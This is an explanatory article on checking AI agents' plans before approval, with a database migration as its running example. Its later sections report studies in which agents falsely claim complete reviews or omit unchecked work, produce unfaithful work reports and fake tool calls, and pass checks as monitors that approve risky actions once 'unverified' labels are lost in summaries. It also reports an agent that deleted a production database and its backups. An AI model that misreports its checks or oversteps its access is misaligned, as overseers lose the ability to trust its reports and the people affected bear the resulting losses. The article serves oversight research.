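Tan and colleagues applied this method to five combinations of agent software and AI model, each of which attempted 87 tasks three times. The attempts covered 38.66% to 45.51% of the rules on average. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 53.26% of the tasks and covered 43.60% of the rules, while OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 32.95% of the tasks but covered 43.73% of the rules. Newer models would complete more tasks but might not cover many more rules, because coverage depends largely on which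 situations the tasks create.

These figures are approximate because an AI model judged whether each attempt covered each rule. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 88.58% of a sample of 359 cases. Two people who independently judged the same cases agreed on 98.05% of them.

Alibaba Cloud uses a related measure to decide which skills it can release. *Are Production Cloud Skills Adequately Tested?* (Si, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company lists every operation a skill calls for, along with its conditions and expected result. For example, if a skill can either reuse an existing network or create a new one, a test that starts with a suitable network covers only the reuse.

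A skill must reach 80% coverage before the company tests how well agents perform with it. At first assessment, the median coverage among 157 skills was 91.3%, but 57 of them (36.3%) fell below 80%. Another 75 met the threshold but still had gaps that led to recommendations. Si and colleagues describe the threshold as company policy, with no theory showing that 80% is enough.

Alibaba Cloud's measure counts an operation as covered if the test scenario should lead to it. Tan and colleagues count only operations the agent performed. Their approach is safer for a specific plan, because a rehearsal may stop early or take an unexpected route.

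### Choosing a denominator for a plan

Coverage can vary greatly depending on the denominator. Suppose the database plan uses two tools (a database program and the email service), has three yes-or-no decisions, and affects 50,000 live records, of which 49,900 were in last night's copy. The company also has ten written rules for this kind of work, and the rehearsal created the conditions for six of them.

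| Denominator | Examined | Coverage | What the figure can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected records | 49,900 of 50,000 | 99.8% | The newest customers are missing |
| Actions | 30 of 40 | 75% | Some actions are far more harmful than others |
| Rules | 6 of 10 | 60% | Nobody may have written down an important rule |
| Tools | 1 of 2 | 50% | The deletion uses the tool that counts as covered |
| Branches | 3 of 6 | 50% | The rehearsal followed only one of eight possible routes |
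| Irreversible actions | 0 of 6 | 0% | The deletion matters much more than an email |

An agent could truthfully report any figure in this table, and there is no general way to convert one into another. Zhu and colleagues describe a proof that some measures of adequacy cannot be converted into others, and add that few existing criteria are convertible. A threshold of 80% therefore means little until someone specifies what is being counted.

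One way to combine several concerns is to weight each action by the harm it could do. If action i has weight wᵢ, weighted coverage is

(sum of wᵢ over the checked actions) / (sum of wᵢ over all actions).

Suppose the company gives a weight of 1 to each of the 30 rehearsed actions and the four that depend on earlier results, 5 to each of the five emails, and 100 to the deletion. The total is 30 + 4 + 25 + 100 = 159, and weighted coverage is 30/159, or about 19%.

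The weights are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. With a weight of 10 for the deletion, coverage would be 30/69, or about 43%. With a weight of 1,000, it would be 30/1,059, or about 3%. All of these are far below 75%, so the general conclusion is more reliable than any exact figure. The weights also leave out how likely each action is to go wrong, which needs a separate estimate.

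Weighting can exaggerate the value of a superficial check. If the agent rehearsed the deletion on the copy, weighted coverage would rise to 130/159, or about 82%. But the rehearsal would test only the command, not whether the new database is complete. The company could split the weight of 100 into 10 for a faulty command and 90 for an incomplete new database. The rehearsal would then add only 10, bringing coverage to 40/159, or about 25%.

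### Who should choose, and what should count as enough?

An agent that decides how to divide its plan into actions can raise the plan's coverage without checking anything more. If it described each of the 30 rehearsed actions as three smaller ones, coverage by action would rise from 75% to 90/100, or 90%. The plan would then pass a threshold of 80% with the emails and the deletion still unchecked. This could happen without any intent to deceive, since there is often no single correct way to divide work into actions.

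The choice should therefore belong to the people who would bear the harm, or to someone who sets policy for them, and they should make it before they see the results. A busy approver shouldn't have to invent a measure for every plan. NASA sets expectations in advance by software class. In its handbook, it suggests 100% statement and branch coverage for the two highest classes, and also full MC/DC for the highest. For lower classes, a technical authority must agree to the figure. A company could set one standard for irreversible actions and another for routine ones.

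Agents can still help with the list. At Alibaba Cloud, they propose what to count and which operations the tests cover, but human reviewers can correct both. The record of what was checked also needs evidence from outside the agent, because an agent may be wrong even about how many files it has read.

For the database move, a reasonable adequacy criterion might require every irreversible action to have either a check aimed at its main danger or a written explanation that the approver accepts. A percentage could then apply to the other 34 actions. The plan can satisfy this criterion, unlike "rehearse every action". The emails would need an explanation, and the deletion would need a comparison of the two live databases just before it runs.

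### When nobody knows the total

Some plans have no definite total number of actions, such as one that also lets the agent repair any records that fail to copy. Suppose there could be from zero to 100 repairs and the rehearsal included none. Coverage by action would be between 30/140 and 30/40, or about 21% to 75%. A single percentage would be misleading, so the agent could report that range, or say that 30 actions passed and the total is unknown.

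The company could also limit the number of repairs allowed under one approval. If the agent had to ask again after 20 repairs, the approver would be accepting at most 60 actions, and coverage would be at least 50%. Even if the percentage were not useful, the limit would stop an unexpectedly large repair job from continuing under the original approval.

In other cases, the total is finite but nobody has a complete list. Alibaba Cloud has this problem because its skills spread their instructions across several files. Three AI agents independently list the operations in each skill, and the process keeps every item any of them finds, since an item only one agent noticed may be real. Human reviewers then add missing items, remove irrelevant ones and settle disagreements. Si and colleagues point out that a missing item creates false confidence and an irrelevant one creates a false gap.

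All three agents run on the same model, Qwen3.7-Max, so they may overlook the same things. For the database move, it would probably help to compare the agent's list with records from elsewhere, such as the database's own list of tables and the access logs that show which programs still use it.

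## How much risk can the unchecked part hold?

An approver with a complete list of the ten unchecked actions would still have to judge how likely they are to go wrong and how bad the result could be. The thirty passes suggest the agent is competent, but they are only limited evidence of how likely the other ten actions are to fail. A simple statistical method can turn a record without failures into an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit is quite high after only thirty trials, and it doesn't really apply to the actions that matter most.

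### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that every action of a certain kind fails with the same probability p, and that actions fail independently of one another. The chance that n trials all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 20%, thirty trials would all pass only about 0.1% of the time, so a clean record makes such a high rate hard to believe. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the 95% upper limit:

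(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n when n is large. For 300 trials, it is about 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who read reports of an operation with no complications, or who have not yet had a disaster themselves.

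For the thirty rehearsed actions in the database example, the exact limit is 9.5%. If ten further actions of the same kind each failed at that rate, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.905¹⁰, or about 63%. So after thirty passes, the plan could still be more likely than not to fail in its last ten actions.

The 63% is a limit, not a best guess. If the company began by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the thirty passes would leave a 10/41 chance, or about 24%, that at least one of the next ten actions fails.

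*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining probabilities from the 3/n rule compounds their pessimism. Suppose the company split the thirty passes into 15 copying steps and 15 indexing steps and calculated a limit for each. Both limits would be about 18%, and five more steps of each kind would seem to have up to an 86% chance of at least one failure. That figure is too pessimistic because it assumes both failure rates are at their upper limits, although the evidence is still the same thirty passes.

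### Thirty passes may not be thirty trials

The formula assumes that the actions are independent, but all thirty ran one after another on a single copy of the database. If that copy lacked the kind of record that causes trouble, none of the thirty actions would have been tested against it. In the extreme case, where they all pass or fail together, the rehearsal amounts to one trial and the upper limit is 95%, which rules out very little.

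Reality is probably somewhere in between. The company could learn more by rehearsing on several copies from different days than by adding more steps to one rehearsal. But there is a more basic problem, which is that even a thousand independent rehearsals of the thirty actions would not test the other ten.

### The unchecked actions are not a random sample

The rehearsal covered the 30 of the 40 actions that were easy and safe to rehearse, and none of the 6 irreversible ones. The features that keep an action out of a rehearsal often make it dangerous too, so the results are a less reliable guide to the other 10 actions than they would be if the 30 had been picked at random.

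An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose routine actions fail once in 200 attempts and the ten hard-to-rehearse actions fail once in five. All thirty routine actions would pass about 86% of the time, so the rehearsal would usually be clean. But the chance of at least one failure among the other ten would be about 89%, well above the supposed limit of 63%.

The emails have had no relevant trials, so the upper limit on their failure rate is 100%. They may still be unlikely to fail, but any reassurance about them has to come from elsewhere, such as the email service's past record or a person who reads the messages.

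### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The 3/n rule applies to a failure that someone has thought of and looked for. A rehearsal can also go wrong in ways that nobody has listed. The Good-Turing estimate addresses these by using outcomes that have occurred exactly once:

chance that the next run has a new outcome ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of runs and f₁ is the number of outcomes seen only once. Suppose the company rehearses the move 200 times on separate copies. In 180 runs everything goes well, 12 runs time out and recover, and five leave duplicate records. The other three each end in a way that no other run did. The estimated chance that the next run will produce a new outcome is 3/200, or 1.5%.

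To see why this works, suppose we compare each of the 200 runs with the other 199. Only the three odd runs had outcomes that appear in none of the others, so each of those three would have been a surprise if it had come last. The chance that the next run is a surprise should therefore be about 3 in 200.

Suppose outcome i has probability pᵢ. The chance that run n is the first to produce it is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all outcomes gives the chance that run n produces something new, and the same sum is the expected value of f₁/n. The calculation doesn't require listing the possible outcomes or even knowing how many there are.

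The company has to decide what counts as a different outcome. If it recorded every run's exact duration, all 200 outcomes would be unique, and the estimate would be a useless 100%. If it recorded only whether the program finished, there might be no outcome that appeared exactly once, and the estimate would then be zero.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought this estimate into software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. He applied it to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to see whether any crash another program. He treated each path through the software as a species.

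One of Böhme's examples is a week of fuzzing on libjpeg-turbo, a program that handles images. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had occurred only once. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about 447/63,600,000, or seven in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million, and the expected wait for a new path had grown from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes. Böhme treats this chance as an upper limit on residual risk, because an input that causes a new kind of crash would also count as a new species.

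A related formula estimates the total number of paths. With S paths found, f₁ of them seen once and f₂ seen twice, the estimate is roughly S + f₁²/(2f₂). After 12 hours, the estimate was about 6,370 paths. After a week, it was 5,408, of which the fuzzer had found 5,392. The 12-hour estimate was too high, but it correctly indicated that many paths were still to be found.

These figures apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Likewise, even a million rehearsals on a copy with no email service would never produce the outcome "customer receives the same email twice", so the Good-Turing estimate would not include it.

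### Two objections to the Good-Turing estimate

The first objection concerns dependence between pieces of code. One run of a program usually passes through many of them, and some always occur together. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the 100th run is the first to take a long, unusual route. That run raises the number of pieces seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021 and the estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability.

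Their solution is to count the runs that contain at least one such piece, not the pieces themselves. Three runs do, so the estimate becomes 3/100. In tests on eight real programs, this correction reduced the median error to about a fifth of the original. The uncorrected estimate is usually too high, which is safer than too low, but a tester who waited for it to fall below a chosen threshold would waste about seven times as much time as one who used the corrected version.

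The other objection is more worrying because it is that the estimates can be too low. Many fuzzers adapt by keeping inputs that reach new code and building on them, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the test. Böhme's 2018 experiments suggested that the estimates worked reasonably well even with an adaptive fuzzer. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates substantially understate the risk in this case, so a tester might need to continue for orders of magnitude longer than the estimates suggest.

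Lee and Böhme later compared three estimates designed for adaptive fuzzers. One understated the chance of a new discovery by a factor of roughly 2,600 on average. Their own estimate was the most accurate but still overstated the chance by a factor of about 30.

If an agent rewrites its script after each failed rehearsal, the earlier rehearsals tested a different plan from the one it will carry out. Restarting the count after every change would be safer, but it may leave very few rehearsals to count.

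### Forecasting rare behavior in AI models

An agent's mistakes also depend on the AI model behind it, and AI developers have been trying to predict how often models will do rare and harmful things. A model can give different answers to the same request, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that a given request will produce a certain bad answer, even if no bad answer has appeared yet. They then use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to predict the highest one in a much larger deployment.

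To do this, they convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases as p increases. Among the riskiest requests, the score tends to follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one request in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a larger n. If a test of 1,000 requests shows how the risk grows from the worst 1 in 100 to the worst 1 in 1,000, they can use the line to predict the risk for the worst 1 in 100,000.

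The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. The researchers also applied the method to multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, but they caution that a model's answers may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

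*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then gives each answer less weight according to how much the alteration increased its likelihood. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that use commercial agents don't have.

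Angell and colleagues' results also suggest that finding no harmful answers when testing one request provides little reassurance about similar requests. They had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request to the model Phi-4, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A small change in an agent's instructions might make a similar difference, though they did not test agents.

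Both teams mostly tested forecasts against more requests of the same kind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) ran a test closer to real use. They had a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave after release, and then compared the predictions with what happened. Across 60 comparisons involving three models, the predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

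Their worst error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real system. The error may be relevant here because it involved a tool, as do all the unchecked actions in an agent's plan.

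This kind of test can't reliably detect very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it. By the 3/n rule, finding no catastrophes in that simulation would still allow a rate as high as three per million, 30 times the true rate in this example.

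Any such probability also depends on which requests the testers choose. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often random prompts cause problems such as extremely long answers. They divide a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, if one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those answers is very long, then one prompt in 100 produces a very long answer. The method can work with as few as 200 tests, but the results vary a lot with the source of the prompts, and the researchers warn against treating them as rates in actual use.

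These forecasts could give an approver a rough starting figure, such as how often a particular agent picks the wrong target when it deletes something. But like other evaluations, they don't cover the details of a specific plan.

### When no probability is defensible

When nobody can justify a figure for the chance of failure, the company can limit the damage instead. If action i can cause a loss of at most Lᵢ, the whole plan can cause a loss of at most the sum of the Lᵢ. This is true however likely the failures are and whether or not they occur together, so the earlier problems with independence don't apply.

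The limits have to come from controls outside the agent, such as restricted permissions, caps on the number of actions, and backups. For the ten unchecked actions, the company might use these:

| Unchecked actions | Control | Worst result that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 5 emails | The service accepts only five messages, with approved wording and addresses | Five customers get an approved message at the wrong time |
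| 4 steps with unsettled targets | The agent's account can change only the new database | The company has to rebuild the new database from the old one |
| 1 deletion | A backup that the agent cannot reach | Some hours of downtime, and the loss of any records newer than the backup |

The controls depend on one another. The company can rebuild the new database from the old one only while the old one exists, so the deletion has to come last, and the agent should get permission for it only once the other steps are done.

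A limit is also only as reliable as the control behind it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database in April 2026 deleted the backups too, so backups within an agent's reach may not limit the loss. Somebody should restore the backup once as a test, since the company would bear the full loss if the backup were unusable.

Some losses are hard to limit. If the new database exposes customers' private data, restoring a backup won't make it private again. For harms like these, the company has to prevent the action, check it directly, or accept a risk it can't quantify.

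### Is one more check worth buying?

Insurers have to put a price on software that has passed all its tests but might still fail. Voas, Voas and Miller, in *A Model for Assessing the Liability of Seemingly Correct Software*, propose a model for them that combines test results with an estimate of the probability that the software is correct. A company can make a simpler calculation before it pays for another check. If p is the chance of a loss, L is its size, and c is the share of such failures that the check would catch in time, then

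average saving = p × c × L

Suppose losing the database would cost $500,000 and has a 0.1% chance of happening. A more thorough rehearsal costs $200 and would catch half of such failures. On average, it saves 0.001 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $250, which is $50 more than it costs, so it is worth buying. This calculation assumes that the rehearsal does no harm and never delays a good plan.

The answer depends heavily on the 0.1%, which is a guess:

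| Chance of losing the database | Average saving | Saving minus the $200 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $25 | −$175 |
| 0.05% | $125 | −$75 |
| 0.08% | $200 | $0 |
| 0.1% | $250 | $50 |
| 1% | $2,500 | $2,300 |

Data may not settle whether to buy the rehearsal, either. Suppose the company finds records of 1,000 comparable deletions, none of which lost any data. If it starts by assuming that every failure rate is equally likely, it estimates the rate at 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, and should buy the rehearsal. Another standard starting assumption, which Williams and colleagues use for behaviors with no recorded cases, gives 0.5/1,001, or about 0.05%, and at that rate the company should not buy it.

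*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* discusses this kind of conflict and recommends starting from what people know about the risk. It also warns against using 95% upper limits in decisions just to be cautious. Here, using the upper limit of 0.3% would make the rehearsal seem to save $750, so the company might overpay for it and have less to spend on better checks.

The company would need about 3,750 independent rehearsals without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below the break-even point of 0.08%. At $200 each, the rehearsals would cost $750,000, which is more than the database is worth.

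A protected backup may be a better purchase than the rehearsal. If it reduced the worst loss from $500,000 to $20,000, it would save $480 on average at a failure rate of 0.1%. At a price of $200, it would pay for itself at any failure rate above about 0.04%, roughly half the break-even rate for the rehearsal. With the backup in place, the rehearsal would save only $10 on average at the same 0.1% failure rate, and the company would need a rate of 2% to justify buying both.

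## Can the agent's own account of its checks be trusted?

Every estimate so far for the database move relies on the agent's report that 30 of 40 actions passed rehearsal. If the agent rehearsed only 20, both the coverage figure and the upper limit on the failure rate are wrong. Tests in 2026 found that agents often overstate how much they have checked, and that even an honest warning can disappear when another AI model summarizes it. Records that the agent doesn't write itself are safer to rely on.

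### Claims to have read files that the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured this with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews many files and writes a short report. The researchers planted defects in each task.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4, including stored card numbers |
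| Review of a Terraform configuration | 100 | 1, a fraud alarm with its response switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4, including missing permission checks |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 incorrect steps |
| Planning a software team's next work period | 519 | 3, including a backup that fails but reports success |

Eight commercial models ran in their own companies' agent software, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs. The commercial models could hold all of a task's files in memory at once, so lack of memory doesn't explain their gaps.

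The test counts a file as touched if the agent saw at least one line that appears in no other file. The line can come from opening the file, from a search, or from a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts). Seeing only the file's name isn't enough.

When an agent left any file untouched, an AI judge compared its report with the list of untouched files. The release check shows the three possible verdicts:

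- **Admission:** Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read about 100 files in full and only searched the rest for particular problems.
- **Omission:** GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them.
- **Explicit overclaim:** In another run, Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read all 221 files, "not a sample", after opening 175.

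Smyth and colleagues call a run misleading if it ends in an omission or an explicit overclaim. They don't try to establish whether the agent meant to deceive.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. They admitted this in 19.6% of those runs. In the other 80.4%, their reports were misleading, either by not mentioning the gap (27.5%) or by falsely claiming a complete review (52.8%). In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full.

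| Model | Runs with untouched files | Misleading, among those runs | False claim of a complete review, among those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 65% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 67% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 75% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 76% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 82% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 83% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 85% | 55% |
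| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 85% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 90% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 95% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 96% | 56% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it usually left out what it hadn't verified. An approver therefore can't assume a report is complete just because every statement in it is true.

### Do subagents help?

Subagents can share the reading, so Smyth and colleagues ran a further experiment with six of the models, requiring subagents in 600 runs and prohibiting them in another 600. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%.

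With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of those reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. Subagents therefore seem worth using for a thorough check, but they don't make the final report trustworthy. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 may pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

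### What the reports missed

In the main experiment, agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that didn't touch every file and left this out of their reports missed 42.0%. Those that admitted it missed 76.8%, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. An honest report can therefore describe a poor review, but the reader at least knows to look further.

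The rule for counting a file as touched is lenient, so the 67.9% figure understates how often agents skipped material. Only 19.3% of runs covered every line the researchers could track. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of those lines. In one of the proof reviews, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 files but saw only 57% of the lines, and its claim to have read all 240 files still counted as accurate.

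The rates shouldn't be applied to every kind of work, because Smyth and colleagues deliberately chose demanding tasks after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. Newer models may do better. The AI judge gave the same verdict eight times out of eight in 91.1% of cases, but this consistency doesn't prove that its verdicts were correct.

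One possible cause is that training rewards a convincing report of success, whether or not the agent did the work. OpenAI reported that rewarding honest admissions of failure reduced false claims by its o3 model. Yet the three GPT-5.6 models, which came later, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues didn't directly test the effect of training.

### Reports from ordinary work

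Agents also overstate their results outside such tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from a random sample of real programming sessions. Of these reports, 37.24% contained at least one claim that was unsupported or contradicted by the agent's own records.

In one session, a user asked an agent to fix missing tables in a database. The agent added code and reported that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The user found out only after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

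An agent's admission of failure seems more reliable than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. These numbers are small, but they suggest giving more weight to "I didn't test this" than to "everything passed".

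In one of the nine reports, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program whose final version it had never run. The same thing could happen in the database move if the agent edits a step after rehearsing it. The approver would then be agreeing to a step that differs from the one that passed.

### How "unverified" disappears from a summary

An accurate account can also lose its warnings before it reaches the approver. Agents often shorten their records into summaries or notes for later use, and a second AI model, called a monitor, may decide whether to allow an action based on the shortened version.

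Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested 11 models as monitors on 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Each action was acceptable only with verified authorization. The monitor read "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" in one version and only "this action is authorized" in the other.

| Monitor | Risky actions approved with the label | Approved without it |
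|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6% | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 99.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% |

Several models, including Mistral-7B, approved most of the actions even with the label. Nine of the 11 monitors were small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and today's leading models may respond differently.

The shorter version also leaves out who made the claim, so the missing label may not explain the whole change. When Hu removed only the label in a separate test on 250 unsafe actions, average approval rose from 62.9% to 73.5%, a much smaller effect.

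The label also made monitors less likely to approve harmless requests, such as restarting a test server. Llama-3.1-8B approved 70% of these requests without the label and 40% with it. The label seems to have made the model more cautious in general, without making it better at telling safe requests from risky ones.

Five models lost the label's meaning in 10–13% of their ordinary summaries. The meaning was lost much more often in notes written for an agent's memory, at 36–90% depending on the model. Hu then passed the requests through a summarizer and a memory system before three monitors saw them. The monitors' approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%, and they no longer refused any harmless requests.

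A better summarizer kept the warning's wording in 98% of cases, but the two monitors in this test still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries often presented the authorization as fact and moved the warning to the end. Adding the label back at the end helped only partly.

Instructing the monitors to require verified authorization worked for two models but backfired for another. It also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse many harmless requests that had verified authorization. The label "unconfirmed" worked at least as well as "unverified", but "requester-reported" was much weaker. With that label, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of risky actions, compared with 16% for "unverified" in the same test.

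Hu studied claims about authorization rather than rehearsals, but a summary could similarly shorten "30 actions passed and the deletion was not rehearsed" to "the rehearsal passed". A person who saw only that version would have no sign that anything was missing.

### Checkers that rarely answer "cannot verify"

A company might ask another AI model to check the agent's claims, but that model may give a definite answer when the evidence doesn't support one. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026), 22 people checked an article about films against a table of data and could use an automatic checker built on GPT-4.1, an older model. Of the six claims the researchers had planted, three were true, two were misleading and one could not be settled from the data.

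The automatic checker returned "unverifiable" in only one of 79 verdicts on these claims, and that verdict was not for the claim the researchers had designed to be unverifiable. It confirmed true claims in 44 of 45 cases. Only five of the 79 verdicts concerned the unverifiable claim, so the evidence on it is limited. The people using the tool correctly identified it as unverifiable in three of those five cases.

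A checker can also find relevant evidence without noticing that it is insufficient. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) tested how well AI models could judge whether two organizations' written policies covered 1,007 security requirements fully, partly or not at all. A policy might require regular reviews of user access without naming who must do them.

When a model had to judge coverage, list gaps and recommend changes all at once, its F1 score, which combines how many cases a method finds with how often its answers are right, was about 65% for each organization. Judging coverage first, and listing gaps only where coverage was incomplete, raised the scores to about 89% and 82%. Confusing full with partial coverage was still one of the main sources of error. A checker for agents' plans could use the same order, first deciding whether each action has full,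 partial or no evidence, then explaining what is missing.

### Computing coverage from the tool record

The simplest remedy is to rely on a log of the agent's commands instead of its own account. The software that runs the commands can record each one, along with the system it ran on and the result. Another program can then compare the log with the plan and calculate how much of the plan the agent checked.

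For the database move, an action would count only if its final version ran on the copy and passed. If the agent had rehearsed 20 of the 40 actions, the approval request would show that count, whatever the agent wrote. This would also catch any action that the agent edited after rehearsing it.

The agent must not be able to change the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of fake tool calls.

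Even an accurate log can show only that a command ran or that text reached the agent, not that the agent understood the text. In OverclaimBench, agents failed to report about 17% of defects even when all the necessary lines had reached them. When models reviewed a faulty proof on its own, some rewrote the faulty step correctly in their reports and then approved the proof. They may have recognized a familiar argument without checking the version in front of them, although Smyth and colleagues caution that this is only one interpretation.

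### Tying each claim to evidence

A log can show that an agent opened a file, but checking what the agent concluded from it requires comparing the conclusion with the file. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, present a system called Sauron that does this in three steps:

1. An AI investigator searches the record of the agent's actions and the final state of the system, then proposes a claim with the exact location of its evidence.
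2. A separate verifier retrieves that evidence. It compares exact values mechanically and uses another AI model for claims that need interpretation.
3. Sauron accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it, and attaches a receipt that lists them.

In one example, an agent said it had updated a spending report. The saved report put Amazon purchases at $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved put them at $1,832.48. Sauron found the mismatch by comparing the report with the data, which a judge reading only the agent's reply could not do.

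Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs, each with one clean run and one with a planted fault. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean runs. A judge that relied on the agent's final response detected 51% of the faults and wrongly flagged 68% of the clean runs. With the full record, the same judge detected 84% and wrongly flagged 13%. Access to the record helped a lot, and checking each claim against its source seems to have helped further. All the runs came from one agent doing personal-assistant tasks, so the results may not apply to a database move.

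Yang and colleagues built a similar detector for programming reports. It scored 93.06% on a version of F1 that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 percentage points higher than the same AI model scored when asked directly to find unfaithful claims.

Sauron would need a change before an approver could use its verdicts directly. It labels each requirement as met or unmet, and it marks anything still undecided when its budget runs out as unmet. This is cautious, but it means an approver can't tell an action that nobody checked from one that failed.

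Checking the claims in a report also can't reveal what the agent left out. If the agent never mentions the deletion, every claim could be well supported while the most dangerous action remains unchecked.

### Fixing the list before the checks begin

To detect omissions, a checker needs a list of what the record should contain. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) separate two requirements: the saved evidence must be enough to recalculate a claim (sufficiency), and every item on a list fixed in advance must have a record (coverage).

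They define sufficiency by comparing possible runs. Let E(τ) be the evidence saved from a run τ, and let c(τ) be the true answer to a question about that run. The evidence is sufficient if, for any two runs,

E(τ₁) = E(τ₂) implies c(τ₁) = c(τ₂).

Suppose the database log saves only the number of records copied. A run with correct access settings and one that lets every employee read the data could produce identical logs, so the log is not enough to show that the settings are right.

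To test coverage, Zhu and Chang signed a list of 30 simulated transactions before running them, and their software produced a receipt for each. With all 30 receipts, the coverage check passed. When they withheld one receipt, the verdict became "inconclusive", even though the other 29 were valid. The receipts added 0.021% to the time the AI models took.

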